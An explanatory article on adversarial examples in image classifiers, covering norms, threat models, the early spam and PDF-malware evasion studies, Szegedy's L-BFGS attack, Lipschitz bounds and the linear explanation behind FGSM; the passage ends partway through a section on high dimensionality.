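# Adversarial examples in deep networks: the original accounts, the FGSM and PGD attacks, and the case of diffusion models

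## What an adversarial example is and how its size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The input is usually a photograph. A person sees the same object in the original and the altered copy, but an image-recognition network labels only the original correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found them for every deep network they tried. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the idea back to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by changing a few well-chosen words while leaving the message readable.

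Researchers study adversarial examples partly for security and partly because ordinary testing misses rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, but someone who searches for it may find it quickly.

### A classifier, its loss and two gradients

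An image classifier is a function that takes in pixel values and returns a label. A grey image of height h and width w enters as a list of h × w numbers, each between 0 and 1. A colour image has three such numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network computes one raw score per class, the logit, and a final step, the softmax function, turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

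pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the largest p, and researchers call that p the network's confidence. Softmax makes the outputs sum to one, but it does not ensure that the network is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 0.9.

The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

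Training lowers this loss by changing the network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. It uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight changes while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to compute the input gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. A positive entry means that brightening that pixel a little raises the loss. Most attacks in the literature use the input gradient to change the image in a direction that raises the loss.

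### Two definitions

Write x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to it. Szegedy and colleagues define the adversarial example by distance. They pick a wrong label t and look for the nearest image that gets it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here f is the classifier, n is the number of pixel values and ‖δ‖₂ is the length of the perturbation. The last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. The answer is a distance that differs from image to image.

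Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix the distance beforehand and look for the most damaging image within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, θ stands for the weights, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation that the attacker may use. The same maximisation is the inner half of the min–max formula used in adversarial training. It yields an image with high loss, which counts as an adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong. With ten classes, the label must be wrong if the correct class has a probability below 0.1 (a loss above 2.3), and it must be right if that probability is above 0.5 (a loss below 0.69). In between, the label depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the other nine classes.

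No one can compute an exact solution to either problem for a large network. A successful attack finds a perturbation that works, but a smaller one may exist. A failed attack doesn't prove that the image is safe, because the attack may be weak.

Both definitions also assume, though their formulas don't state it, that the true label has not changed. If the attacker's edits turn a 3 into an 8, a network that answers "8" has made no mistake. Szegedy and colleagues defend the assumption for tiny changes, which do not normally alter what an image shows, and Carlini and colleagues explicitly give it as the reason for restricting attackers to small changes. The assumption holds only for changes up to some size. On black-and-white digits, a budget of 0.5 per pixel lets an attacker turn every pixel mid-grey, so that all digits become the same blank square. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance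 and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that once the budget is large enough to change the true class, a network that keeps its original answer for every allowed change is too stable and misclassifies the images whose class has changed.

### Three data sets and three measures of size

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The standard version of ImageNet contains large photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks commonly receive them at 224 × 224 pixels.

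The size of a perturbation is a single number that stands for hundreds or thousands of pixel changes, and papers compute it in different ways. The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. It ignores how many others change. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change count. Root-mean-square (RMS) distortion divides that sum by n before taking the root:

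RMS = √(Σ δᵢ² / n) = ‖δ‖₂ / √n

Szegedy and colleagues report their results as RMS distortion. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the Euclidean norm as "root-mean-square", but their formula doesn't divide by n. Confusing the two measures on MNIST gives a value that is wrong by a factor of 28.

That factor is the square root of 784, the number of pixels in a digit. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.25, the max norm and the RMS distortion are both 0.25, and the Euclidean norm is 0.25 × 28 = 7. An RMS distortion of 0.06, typical of the 2013 attacks on MNIST, corresponds to a Euclidean norm of 0.06 × 28, or about 1.7, which is roughly a quarter as large. Changes with the same Euclidean norm can be spread across the pixels very differently. Flipping three pixels from black to white also gives a Euclidean norm of about 1.7 (the square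 root of 3), with a max norm of 1.

Euclidean norms from different data sets are not comparable either, because n differs. The following figures are for a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255:

| Data set | Values per image (n) | √n | Max norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.031 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 0.031 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 388 | 0.031 | 12.2 |

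The fraction 8/255 comes from how computers store images. Each value takes one of 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on the 0–1 scale. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, allows every value to move up or down by at most eight levels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use the storage format to argue for the max norm. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to a perturbation in which every change is smaller than that. Papers use different scales, so their values of ε can't always be compared directly. Goodfellow et al.'s ε of 0.007 for a photograph of a panda corresponds to one brightness level after the network's rescaling, whereas one level on the 0–1 scale is 0.0039.

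Budgets differ between data sets. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives 0.3 as the typical max-norm budget for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, almost a tenfold difference. MNIST allows a larger budget because each pixel is, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, roughly either ink or no ink. People can still read the digits easily when each pixel moves by 0.25, but a change of that size would ruin a photograph.

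### What the attacker wants and knows

In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. Untargeted attacks are easier, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, and on ImageNet they can succeed by making the network mistake one breed of dog for another. Carlini and Wagner therefore report targeted results for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one. Older security papers use "targeted" differently. Biggio and Roli keep it for attacks aimed at particular samples or users, and describe an attack that seeks a chosen wrong label as one with a "specific" error.

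Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the network and read its outputs, which may be probabilities or only labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that recent black-box methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. It also recognises gray-box attacks, in which the attacker may, for instance, know the network's architecture but not its weights.

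In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, makes white-box adversarial examples against it, and sends these to the target in the hope that they work there too. This requires no gradients from the target. The attacker knows less about the target than in a white-box attack, but always knows something. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training images showed animals.

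A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest white-box attack, and more than 64% under transfer attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret. A network that resists every attacker who knows its weights also resists attackers who don't, but the converse does not hold.

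They also ask for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. A defence can make gradients useless without removing any adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. A standard gradient attack then fails and the network looks safe, but an attack that estimates the gradient another way or uses a different loss can still succeed.

### Clean and robust accuracy

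Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An attack may miss perturbations that would fool the network, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A common remedy is to run several attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, is the best-known example.

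*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) computes robust accuracy at budget ε as the share of test images whose shortest successful perturbation is longer than ε. For an image that the network already gets wrong, that length is zero. Plotted against ε, robust accuracy therefore starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows.

Two networks' curves of robust accuracy against budget can cross, so the network that is more robust at one budget may be less robust at another. Scionis and colleagues found that this happens often. When they moved away from the customary Euclidean budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. Under the max norm on ImageNet, all ten networks shifted by at least two places. A robust accuracy means very little without its norm and budget, and even with them it describes robustness only at that budget.

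### Small norms and what people see

Researchers want a perturbation that a person would not notice, or that at least would not change the person's answer. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that it uses a max-norm bound instead because "visually indistinguishable" depends on human perception and is hard to define rigorously. The bound is easy to check and to compute with, and at the smallest sizes it is hard to dispute as a substitute. For example, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see.

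At larger sizes, the norm is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people hardly notice a slight rotation or shift, though it produces a large norm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that faint noise stands out on a clear, even surface, though its norm is small. Changes with the same norm can also look different. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the example of altering one corner pixel and altering every pixel by the same amount, which have the same max norm. Using the Euclidean norm instead does not reliably solve the problem. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) shows two adversarial photographs, both with a max norm of 16 brightness levels. The change to a mountain scene is plainly visible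 and the change to a koala is not, though the change to the mountain scene has the smaller Euclidean norm.

In a user study in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers shown pairs of face photographs did no better than chance at picking out the copy altered at 4/255. At the customary 8/255, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found the change perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images. It also measured its perturbations with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features, on which identical images score 0. They averaged 0.067, close to the 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and far above the 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports an LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and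 0.40 at 32/255.

Such scores rank the budgets sensibly, but they do not show where people begin to see a change. A behavioural experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that no pixel norm matches human judgements of what counts as a small change. The more elaborate measures it tried, including a distance based on deep-network features, did not match them either.

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real ones, who may rotate an image or, with malware, change a file as much as they like as long as it still runs. They still defend the restriction because it defines a problem precise enough to make progress on. They also think a network that fails against small norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers. However, a network that withstands those perturbations may still fail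 against changes outside the bound.

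## The first demonstrations: searching for the nearest misclassified image

In 2013 two groups published attacks that use the gradient of a trained classifier to find inputs it misclassifies. One group worked on computer security and wanted to know whether malware could get past a detector. It set a limit on the size of the change and looked for the most damaging change within that limit. The other group, which studied what deep networks learn about images, looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label.

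### Spam filters and malware detectors

The spam filters that researchers attacked in 2004 were linear classifiers, which add up one weight for each word in a message and compare the total with a threshold. Biggio and Roli recount that attackers started with the words with the largest weights, so a few changes were enough to evade the filter. Before 2010, defenders responded by training filters with more even weights, which forced spammers to change more words. Attacks on malware detectors began similarly. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), attackers mostly used rules of thumb to make a malicious file look more like a harmless one, until optimisation proved more effective.

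Meanwhile the idea spread that nonlinear classifiers were safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Against a nonlinear version, their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They couldn't explain this rigorously, but suspected that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for this one. An attacker doesn't have to invert the transformation, because the gradient of the classifier's score shows which features to change and in which direction.

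Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, attacked a neural network with one hidden layer and two kinds of support vector machine (SVM) in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). An SVM is a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side. The linear kind uses a weighted sum of the features, and the RBF kind compares the input with stored training examples, which allows a curved boundary. Earlier studies of evasion had covered only linear classifiers and others that confine one of the two classes to a convex region, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014).

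In the notation used here, the attack solves

minimise g(x + δ) subject to d(x + δ, x) ≤ ε

The score g is positive for files that the detector classifies as malicious and negative for the rest, and d is a distance chosen to suit the application. The attack lowers the score as far as it can instead of stopping at the decision boundary, because a defender could catch a file that barely crosses it by shifting the threshold slightly. The attack takes a step of fixed length against the gradient, returns to the edge of the allowed region if the step has left it, and repeats until the score stops falling.

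Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST digits to tell 3s from 7s. They let the attack change a 3 by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, about six per pixel on average. The SVM classified the altered digit as a 7, though it hardly resembled one.

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detector counts how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in a file. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past the linear SVM. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight, usually /Linearized.

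The RBF SVM resisted the attack longer, and the neural network seemed much more robust, largely because of unintended gradient masking. The network's score is nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient there is close to zero and the attack stalled after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that rewards resemblance to known harmless files. This gave the attack a direction to follow in the flat regions, and far more files evaded the network.

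Attacks also succeeded almost as often when the attacker built them using a substitute model instead of the detector itself. The attacker trained the substitute on only 100 files, using labels obtained from the detector.

Many later papers date the field to the 2014 conference version of Szegedy and colleagues' work. Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the 2013 PDF study and so have an interest in the matter, call this a misconception. They accept that the two groups made the discovery in parallel, from different starting points. They claim earlier use of high-confidence attacks, projected gradient steps and substitute classifiers, all of which appear in the PDF study. They also claim the first adversarial MNIST digits against nonlinear classifiers, but the study's digit classifier was a linear SVM, and its attacks on nonlinear classifiers used only PDF files.

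The PDF study doesn't address changes that people can't see, because malware only has to keep working and no one inspects its keyword counts. Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks for classifying photographs fail under changes too small to notice. Their paper's thirteen references include no work on spam or malware. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group had expected to need visible changes to the object or its background.

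### How the 2013 image attack works

Szegedy and colleagues tested a smoothness assumption: if a network labels a photograph correctly, it also gives the correct class a high probability for every image very close to that photograph. To look for exceptions, they searched for the shortest δ that makes the network give the image a chosen wrong label t, which is the minimum-distance problem from the previous section.

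This problem is hard to solve directly. The label stays constant as the image changes and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) also shows that finding the nearest image with any wrong label is a non-convex problem, even for a linear classifier. The correctly labelled images fill a convex region and the attacker wants the nearest point outside it, so a search can settle on one side of the region when another side is closer.

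Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c·|δ| + L(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

L is the loss measured against the wrong label t, so it falls as the network becomes more confident of t. The positive constant c sets the penalty for each unit of change. Both terms now vary smoothly enough for an optimiser to work with.

The optimiser was L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno). Ordinary gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, while L-BFGS also compares the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better directions and step lengths. The box-constrained version keeps every pixel value in the valid range. Such methods are impractical for training a large network, which may have hundreds of millions of weights, but here the only variables are the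 pixel values, which are far fewer. Tabacof and Valle, who ran essentially the same attack, had 784 variables for an MNIST digit and 146,523 for a colour photograph.

The remaining choice is c. A small example shows what it does. Suppose that a classifier has two classes and the attacker may change only one pixel. The logit of the wrong label starts 2 behind and gains 10 on the other for each unit of brightness, so the nearest misclassified image is at a change of 0.2. Minimising c·|δ| + L with the cross-entropy loss gives these results:

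| c | Change to the pixel | Lead of the wrong label's logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 2.2 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.4 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | tie |
| 6 | 0.16 | −0.4 | correct |
| 9 | 0 | −2 | correct |

If c is small, the optimiser moves the image well past the boundary to lower the loss further, but if c is too large, it may stop before the boundary or leave the image unchanged. The smallest successful change comes from the largest c that still succeeds, which is just below 5 in this example.

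Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the "minimum c" that succeeds. In their formula c multiplies |δ|, so the minimum would give the largest changes. The wording makes sense if the constant multiplies the loss instead. Tabacof and Valle describe their constant this way and look for the lowest value that works. Carlini and Wagner keep c on the distance and look for the value that gives the closest adversarial example, which is clearly what Szegedy and colleagues meant.

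Finding the constant c takes repeated runs of L-BFGS. Tabacof and Valle double c until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between a failing value and a successful one. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, save time by choosing one c for each network so that about 99% of the altered digits fool it.

This procedure would find the nearest misclassified image exactly if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the distances reported in 2013 are only upper bounds on the true minimum. Carlini and Wagner's attacks later produced smaller distortions than the best earlier attacks did in all their comparisons on undefended networks.

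### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues report that their search succeeded for every network and image they tried. On MNIST, they attacked six models and measured the average RMS distortion that reduced accuracy on the training digits to 0%. The weight penalty in the table is a term added during training to keep the weights small.

| Model | Error on clean test digits | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
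|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The two networks with hidden layers make less than a quarter as many errors on clean digits as the best linear model, but changes of about the same size make all three misclassify images. The model that requires the largest changes gets a fifth of the clean digits wrong. So for these six models, accuracy on clean digits does not predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

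Random changes of the same size have very little effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the two networks with hidden layers, although changes of about 0.06 in the right direction made them misclassify every digit. Szegedy and colleagues also show digits under noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. A person can hardly read these digits, but the classifier still classified 51% of them correctly.

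On photographs the changes were smaller still. For AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508, or between one and two of the 256 brightness levels. The paper shows several of the altered photographs, chosen at random, and AlexNet labelled each one an ostrich. The changes are hard to see even with the originals alongside, so the paper also shows the changes magnified ten times. The attack also worked on a car detector built on a network of about a billion parameters, trained without labels on some ten million images from YouTube. Szegedy and colleagues reported no results for convolutional networks on MNIST, but Gu and Rigazio tested one a year later, and the attack fooled it on every digit.

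The paper was influential because it also found that some of the altered digits fooled other networks trained on an entirely different set of digit images, and that mixing adversarial examples into the training data lowered one network's test error.

### A bound on how far the output can move

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how strongly a small change to the input could affect a network's output at worst. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

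‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ K·‖δ‖ for every x and every δ

where φ(x) is the output of the last layer. If K is 3, the output can never move more than three times as far as the input did.

K is hard to compute for a network with many layers, but the product of the bounds for the separate layers gives an upper bound. If the first layer stretches any change by a factor of at most K₁, a change of length ‖δ‖ reaches the second layer with a length of at most K₁·‖δ‖. If the second layer stretches any change by at most K₂, the length after that layer is at most K₂·K₁·‖δ‖, and each later layer multiplies the bound by its own factor.

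A typical layer computes max(0, Wx + b). Adding the constant b doesn't change the distance between two vectors, and replacing negative values with zero never increases it. Only the matrix W can increase the distance, by at most a factor equal to its largest singular value. Szegedy and colleagues used a Fourier transform to compute this maximum for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each patch, don't increase the distance.

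The resulting bounds for AlexNet are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product is about 790,000. The product excludes the network's contrast-normalisation layers, which have their own bounds.

What such a number is worth depends on how far the correct class is ahead. Suppose its logit leads all the others by m. To close that gap the output must move by at least m/√2, which happens when the leading logit falls by m/2 and a rival rises by m/2. The label is therefore safe as long as

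‖δ‖ < m / (√2·K)

With a lead of 10 and K equal to 790,000, the safe distance is about 0.000009. The smallest change an 8-bit image can store, one brightness level in one colour value of one pixel, is a distance of 0.0039. That is more than 400 times the safe distance, so the guarantee covers no change to such an image. If K were 1, the safe distance would be about 7, which would have ruled out AlexNet's adversarial examples, since they lie at a Euclidean distance of roughly 2.5 (0.0065 × 388, for images of 224 × 224 pixels).

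Szegedy and colleagues note that large bounds don't imply adversarial examples, although small ones rule them out. The product of the layers' bounds may be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, one layer might multiply one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer might do the opposite. Each has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Multiplying the bounds assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and that no unit along the way cuts the change off at zero.

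The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, gave another reason to doubt that the Lipschitz constant explains what happens close to real images. The constant is a global property, determined by the worst point in the whole input space, which may be nowhere near a photograph.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. Gu and Rigazio tried a related penalty, on how sharply each layer responds to small changes around the training digits. The penalty raised the average distortion the attack needed by 8% to 27%, depending on the network, but the attack still succeeded on every digit. Clean error rose slightly in all but one case.

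### Pockets like the rational numbers

A network that does well on new test images seems to have learned the classes. Szegedy and colleagues were therefore puzzled that, near almost every one of those images, the network mislabels another that looks the same.

They offered a possible explanation in their discussion. Adversarial examples might be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet still be dense, "much like the rational numbers", meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to every point. There is a fraction between any two real numbers, yet a real number picked at random from an interval is a fraction with probability zero. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit. They also said they did not have a deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

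Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones, correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. It makes no mistakes on randomly drawn real numbers, but there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to each of them. A classifier can therefore have perfect test accuracy and still have adversarial examples everywhere. Tanay and Griffin then asked why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues had pointed only to the high nonlinearity of deep networks, which does not explain how training would do this. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) raised the same objection, that a learned boundary resembling the distribution of the rationals would be very unusual.

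The analogy with the rational numbers can't be literally right. The logits of these networks change continuously with the input, so if a wrong label has the strictly highest logit at one image, it also has the highest logit throughout some small ball around that image. An adversarial example therefore always lies in a region with some volume, whereas every interval around a rational number contains irrational numbers. The conjecture can only mean that the regions are small and scattered, which one can test by adding noise to an adversarial example and checking whether the network still misclassifies it.

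In 2014, Gu and Rigazio tried to restore the correct labels of adversarial digits with noise and blurring, at first assuming that the pockets of adversarial images were small and local. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, added to the input and hidden layers of their convolutional MNIST network, restored the correct label for a little over a third of the adversarial digits. Strong blurring restored it for somewhat more than half, but raised the error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4%. Neither method brought the error on adversarial digits close to the error on clean ones. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the blind spots are fairly large and locally continuous.

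Tabacof and Valle measured the same thing more systematically on two MNIST classifiers and one ImageNet network. For each, they made 125 adversarial images and added random noise 100 times at each of a range of strengths. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation to move images completely out of the adversarial region, especially on ImageNet. The original images were even more stable under noise, so the adversarial regions are less solid than the correct ones around them.

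These experiments are evidence against tiny isolated pockets. They don't test the other part of the conjecture, that such inputs are improbable, since a region can be large compared with a perturbation and still contain almost no natural photographs. Shalizi's reading group had discussed that part in November 2014. One member remarked that a classifier could get a dense set of inputs wrong without affecting its average error, and Shalizi implied that it would be hard to prove that such a set of adversarial dog images exists. Another wondered whether the cause might be more ordinary. In a space with very many dimensions, most of a solid body's volume lies close to its surface, so most images may be near some class boundary even without pockets.

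## The linear explanation: many small changes add up

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks have adversarial examples because the networks are so nonlinear. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued that the networks are too linear. They pointed out that plain linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, which extreme nonlinearity can't explain.

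### The argument for a linear score

The score of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the dot product w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who adds δ to the image changes the score to w·x + w·δ.

Suppose that the attacker wants to raise the score and may change each pixel by at most ε. Pixel i contributes wᵢδᵢ to the shift, which is at most ε|wᵢ|. The pixels contribute independently, so the attacker can reach the maximum at all of them at once, by brightening every pixel with a positive weight and darkening every pixel with a negative one:

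δ = ε·sign(w)

w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

Here m is the average size of a weight. Subtracting the same δ lowers the score by the same amount. The max norm of the perturbation stays at ε as the number of pixels n increases, but the shift in the score grows with n.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose that every weight has size 0.1 and each pixel can change by at most 0.25. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, each pixel shifts it by only 0.025, but together they shift it by 784 × 0.025 = 19.6. If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, the shifts mostly cancel. Their total is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.025 × √784 = 0.7. The aligned shift of 19.6 is 28 standard deviations from that average, so random noise of the same size will practically never match it.

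When all the weights are the same size, the aligned shift is √n times the standard deviation of the random shift, or 388 times for an ImageNet photograph. This fits the 2013 results on MNIST, where random noise did far less harm than smaller changes in the right direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability. Their model told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. For such a model, ε·sign(w) is exactly the worst perturbation with max norm at most ε. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate to 99%. The attacker can change a digit's classification whenever its score is less than ε·m·n from the threshold, so nearly all the 3s and 7s must have been that close.

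### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them mostly from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. A long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, designed for sequences such as text, carries its memory forward largely by addition. Engineers carefully tune even sigmoid units, which follow an S-shaped curve, to operate mostly near the middle, where the curve is almost straight.

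A network of ReLU or maxout units is piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, and the same function stays the largest in each maxout unit, every logit is exactly a linear function of the pixels. The weights of that function are the entries of the logit's input gradient, written g here. Near the original image, therefore,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ

and the attacker can use sign(g) in place of sign(w). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this with the gradient of the loss.

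The approximation is good only if the gradient stays roughly the same between x and x + δ. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that it does and supported this with experiments, but did not prove it.

### The experiments of 2014

In one experiment they took a handwritten 4, added the FGSM perturbation at many strengths, both positive and negative, and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. The curves were made up of long, nearly straight pieces. Once the label became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of strengths. Adversarial examples along that line therefore form a continuous stretch, which contradicts the idea that they lie in fine pockets. The noise experiments of Gu and Rigazio and of Tabacof and Valle also contradict that idea. Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* describes a similar plot for a photograph of a car, where the logits behave linearly far from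 the data.

The plots are weaker evidence for linearity than they look. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, with a finite number of pieces, so its logits must become exactly linear far enough in any direction. The hypothesis depends on how the logits behave between the image and the adversarial example, and the plots cover such a wide range that this short stretch takes up little of them.

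A linear function's score keeps growing with distance, so a linear classifier would be overconfident far from its training data. In another experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether networks are too. They fed 10,000 images of noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted any probability above 0.5 as an error. A maxout network with a softmax output made an error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression, the linear classifier for several classes, made an error on 59.8%.

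Goodfellow and colleagues call radial basis function (RBF) networks naturally immune to adversarial examples, in the sense that they have low confidence when they misclassify them. An RBF network stores a centre for each class, and the probability of the class falls rapidly with distance from that centre. Its outputs don't have to add up to one, so all can be close to zero at once. Against FGSM at ε = 0.25, an RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

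That conclusion rests on a single-step attack. An RBF output is nearly flat far from its centre, and the 2013 attacks on PDF detectors had already stalled where a score was flat, so a stronger attack might have found mistakes with higher confidence. RBF networks also generalise poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with similar quadratic units, every model that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its own training data. They inferred a tension between making models linear enough to train easily and making them nonlinear enough to resist perturbations.

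"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging would remove. The test used an average of twelve maxout networks trained on MNIST with different random seeds. FGSM examples made against the whole ensemble at ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for a single network. Examples made against only one member still fooled the ensemble 87.9% of the time. A model trained to generate digits as well as label them was no more resistant to adversarial examples.

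The ensemble result fits the linear account, because an average of nearly linear functions with similar weights is also nearly linear, with similar weights. It also fits other accounts, because averaging would not remove a weakness that all twelve networks learned from their shared training data, whether or not that weakness was related to linearity.

Training on noisy digits didn't help much either. A network trained with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel had an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples, and one trained with uniform noise between those limits had an error rate of 90.4%. The dot-product argument predicts this, because the expected dot product of such noise with any fixed weight vector is zero, so the noise hardly ever points in the direction that harms the network.

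### Does high dimension make it worse?

Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that the argument accounts only for the shift in the score and leaves out the score itself. w·δ grows with the number of pixels, but so does w·x. The ratio between the two is what matters, and they argued that it stays constant.

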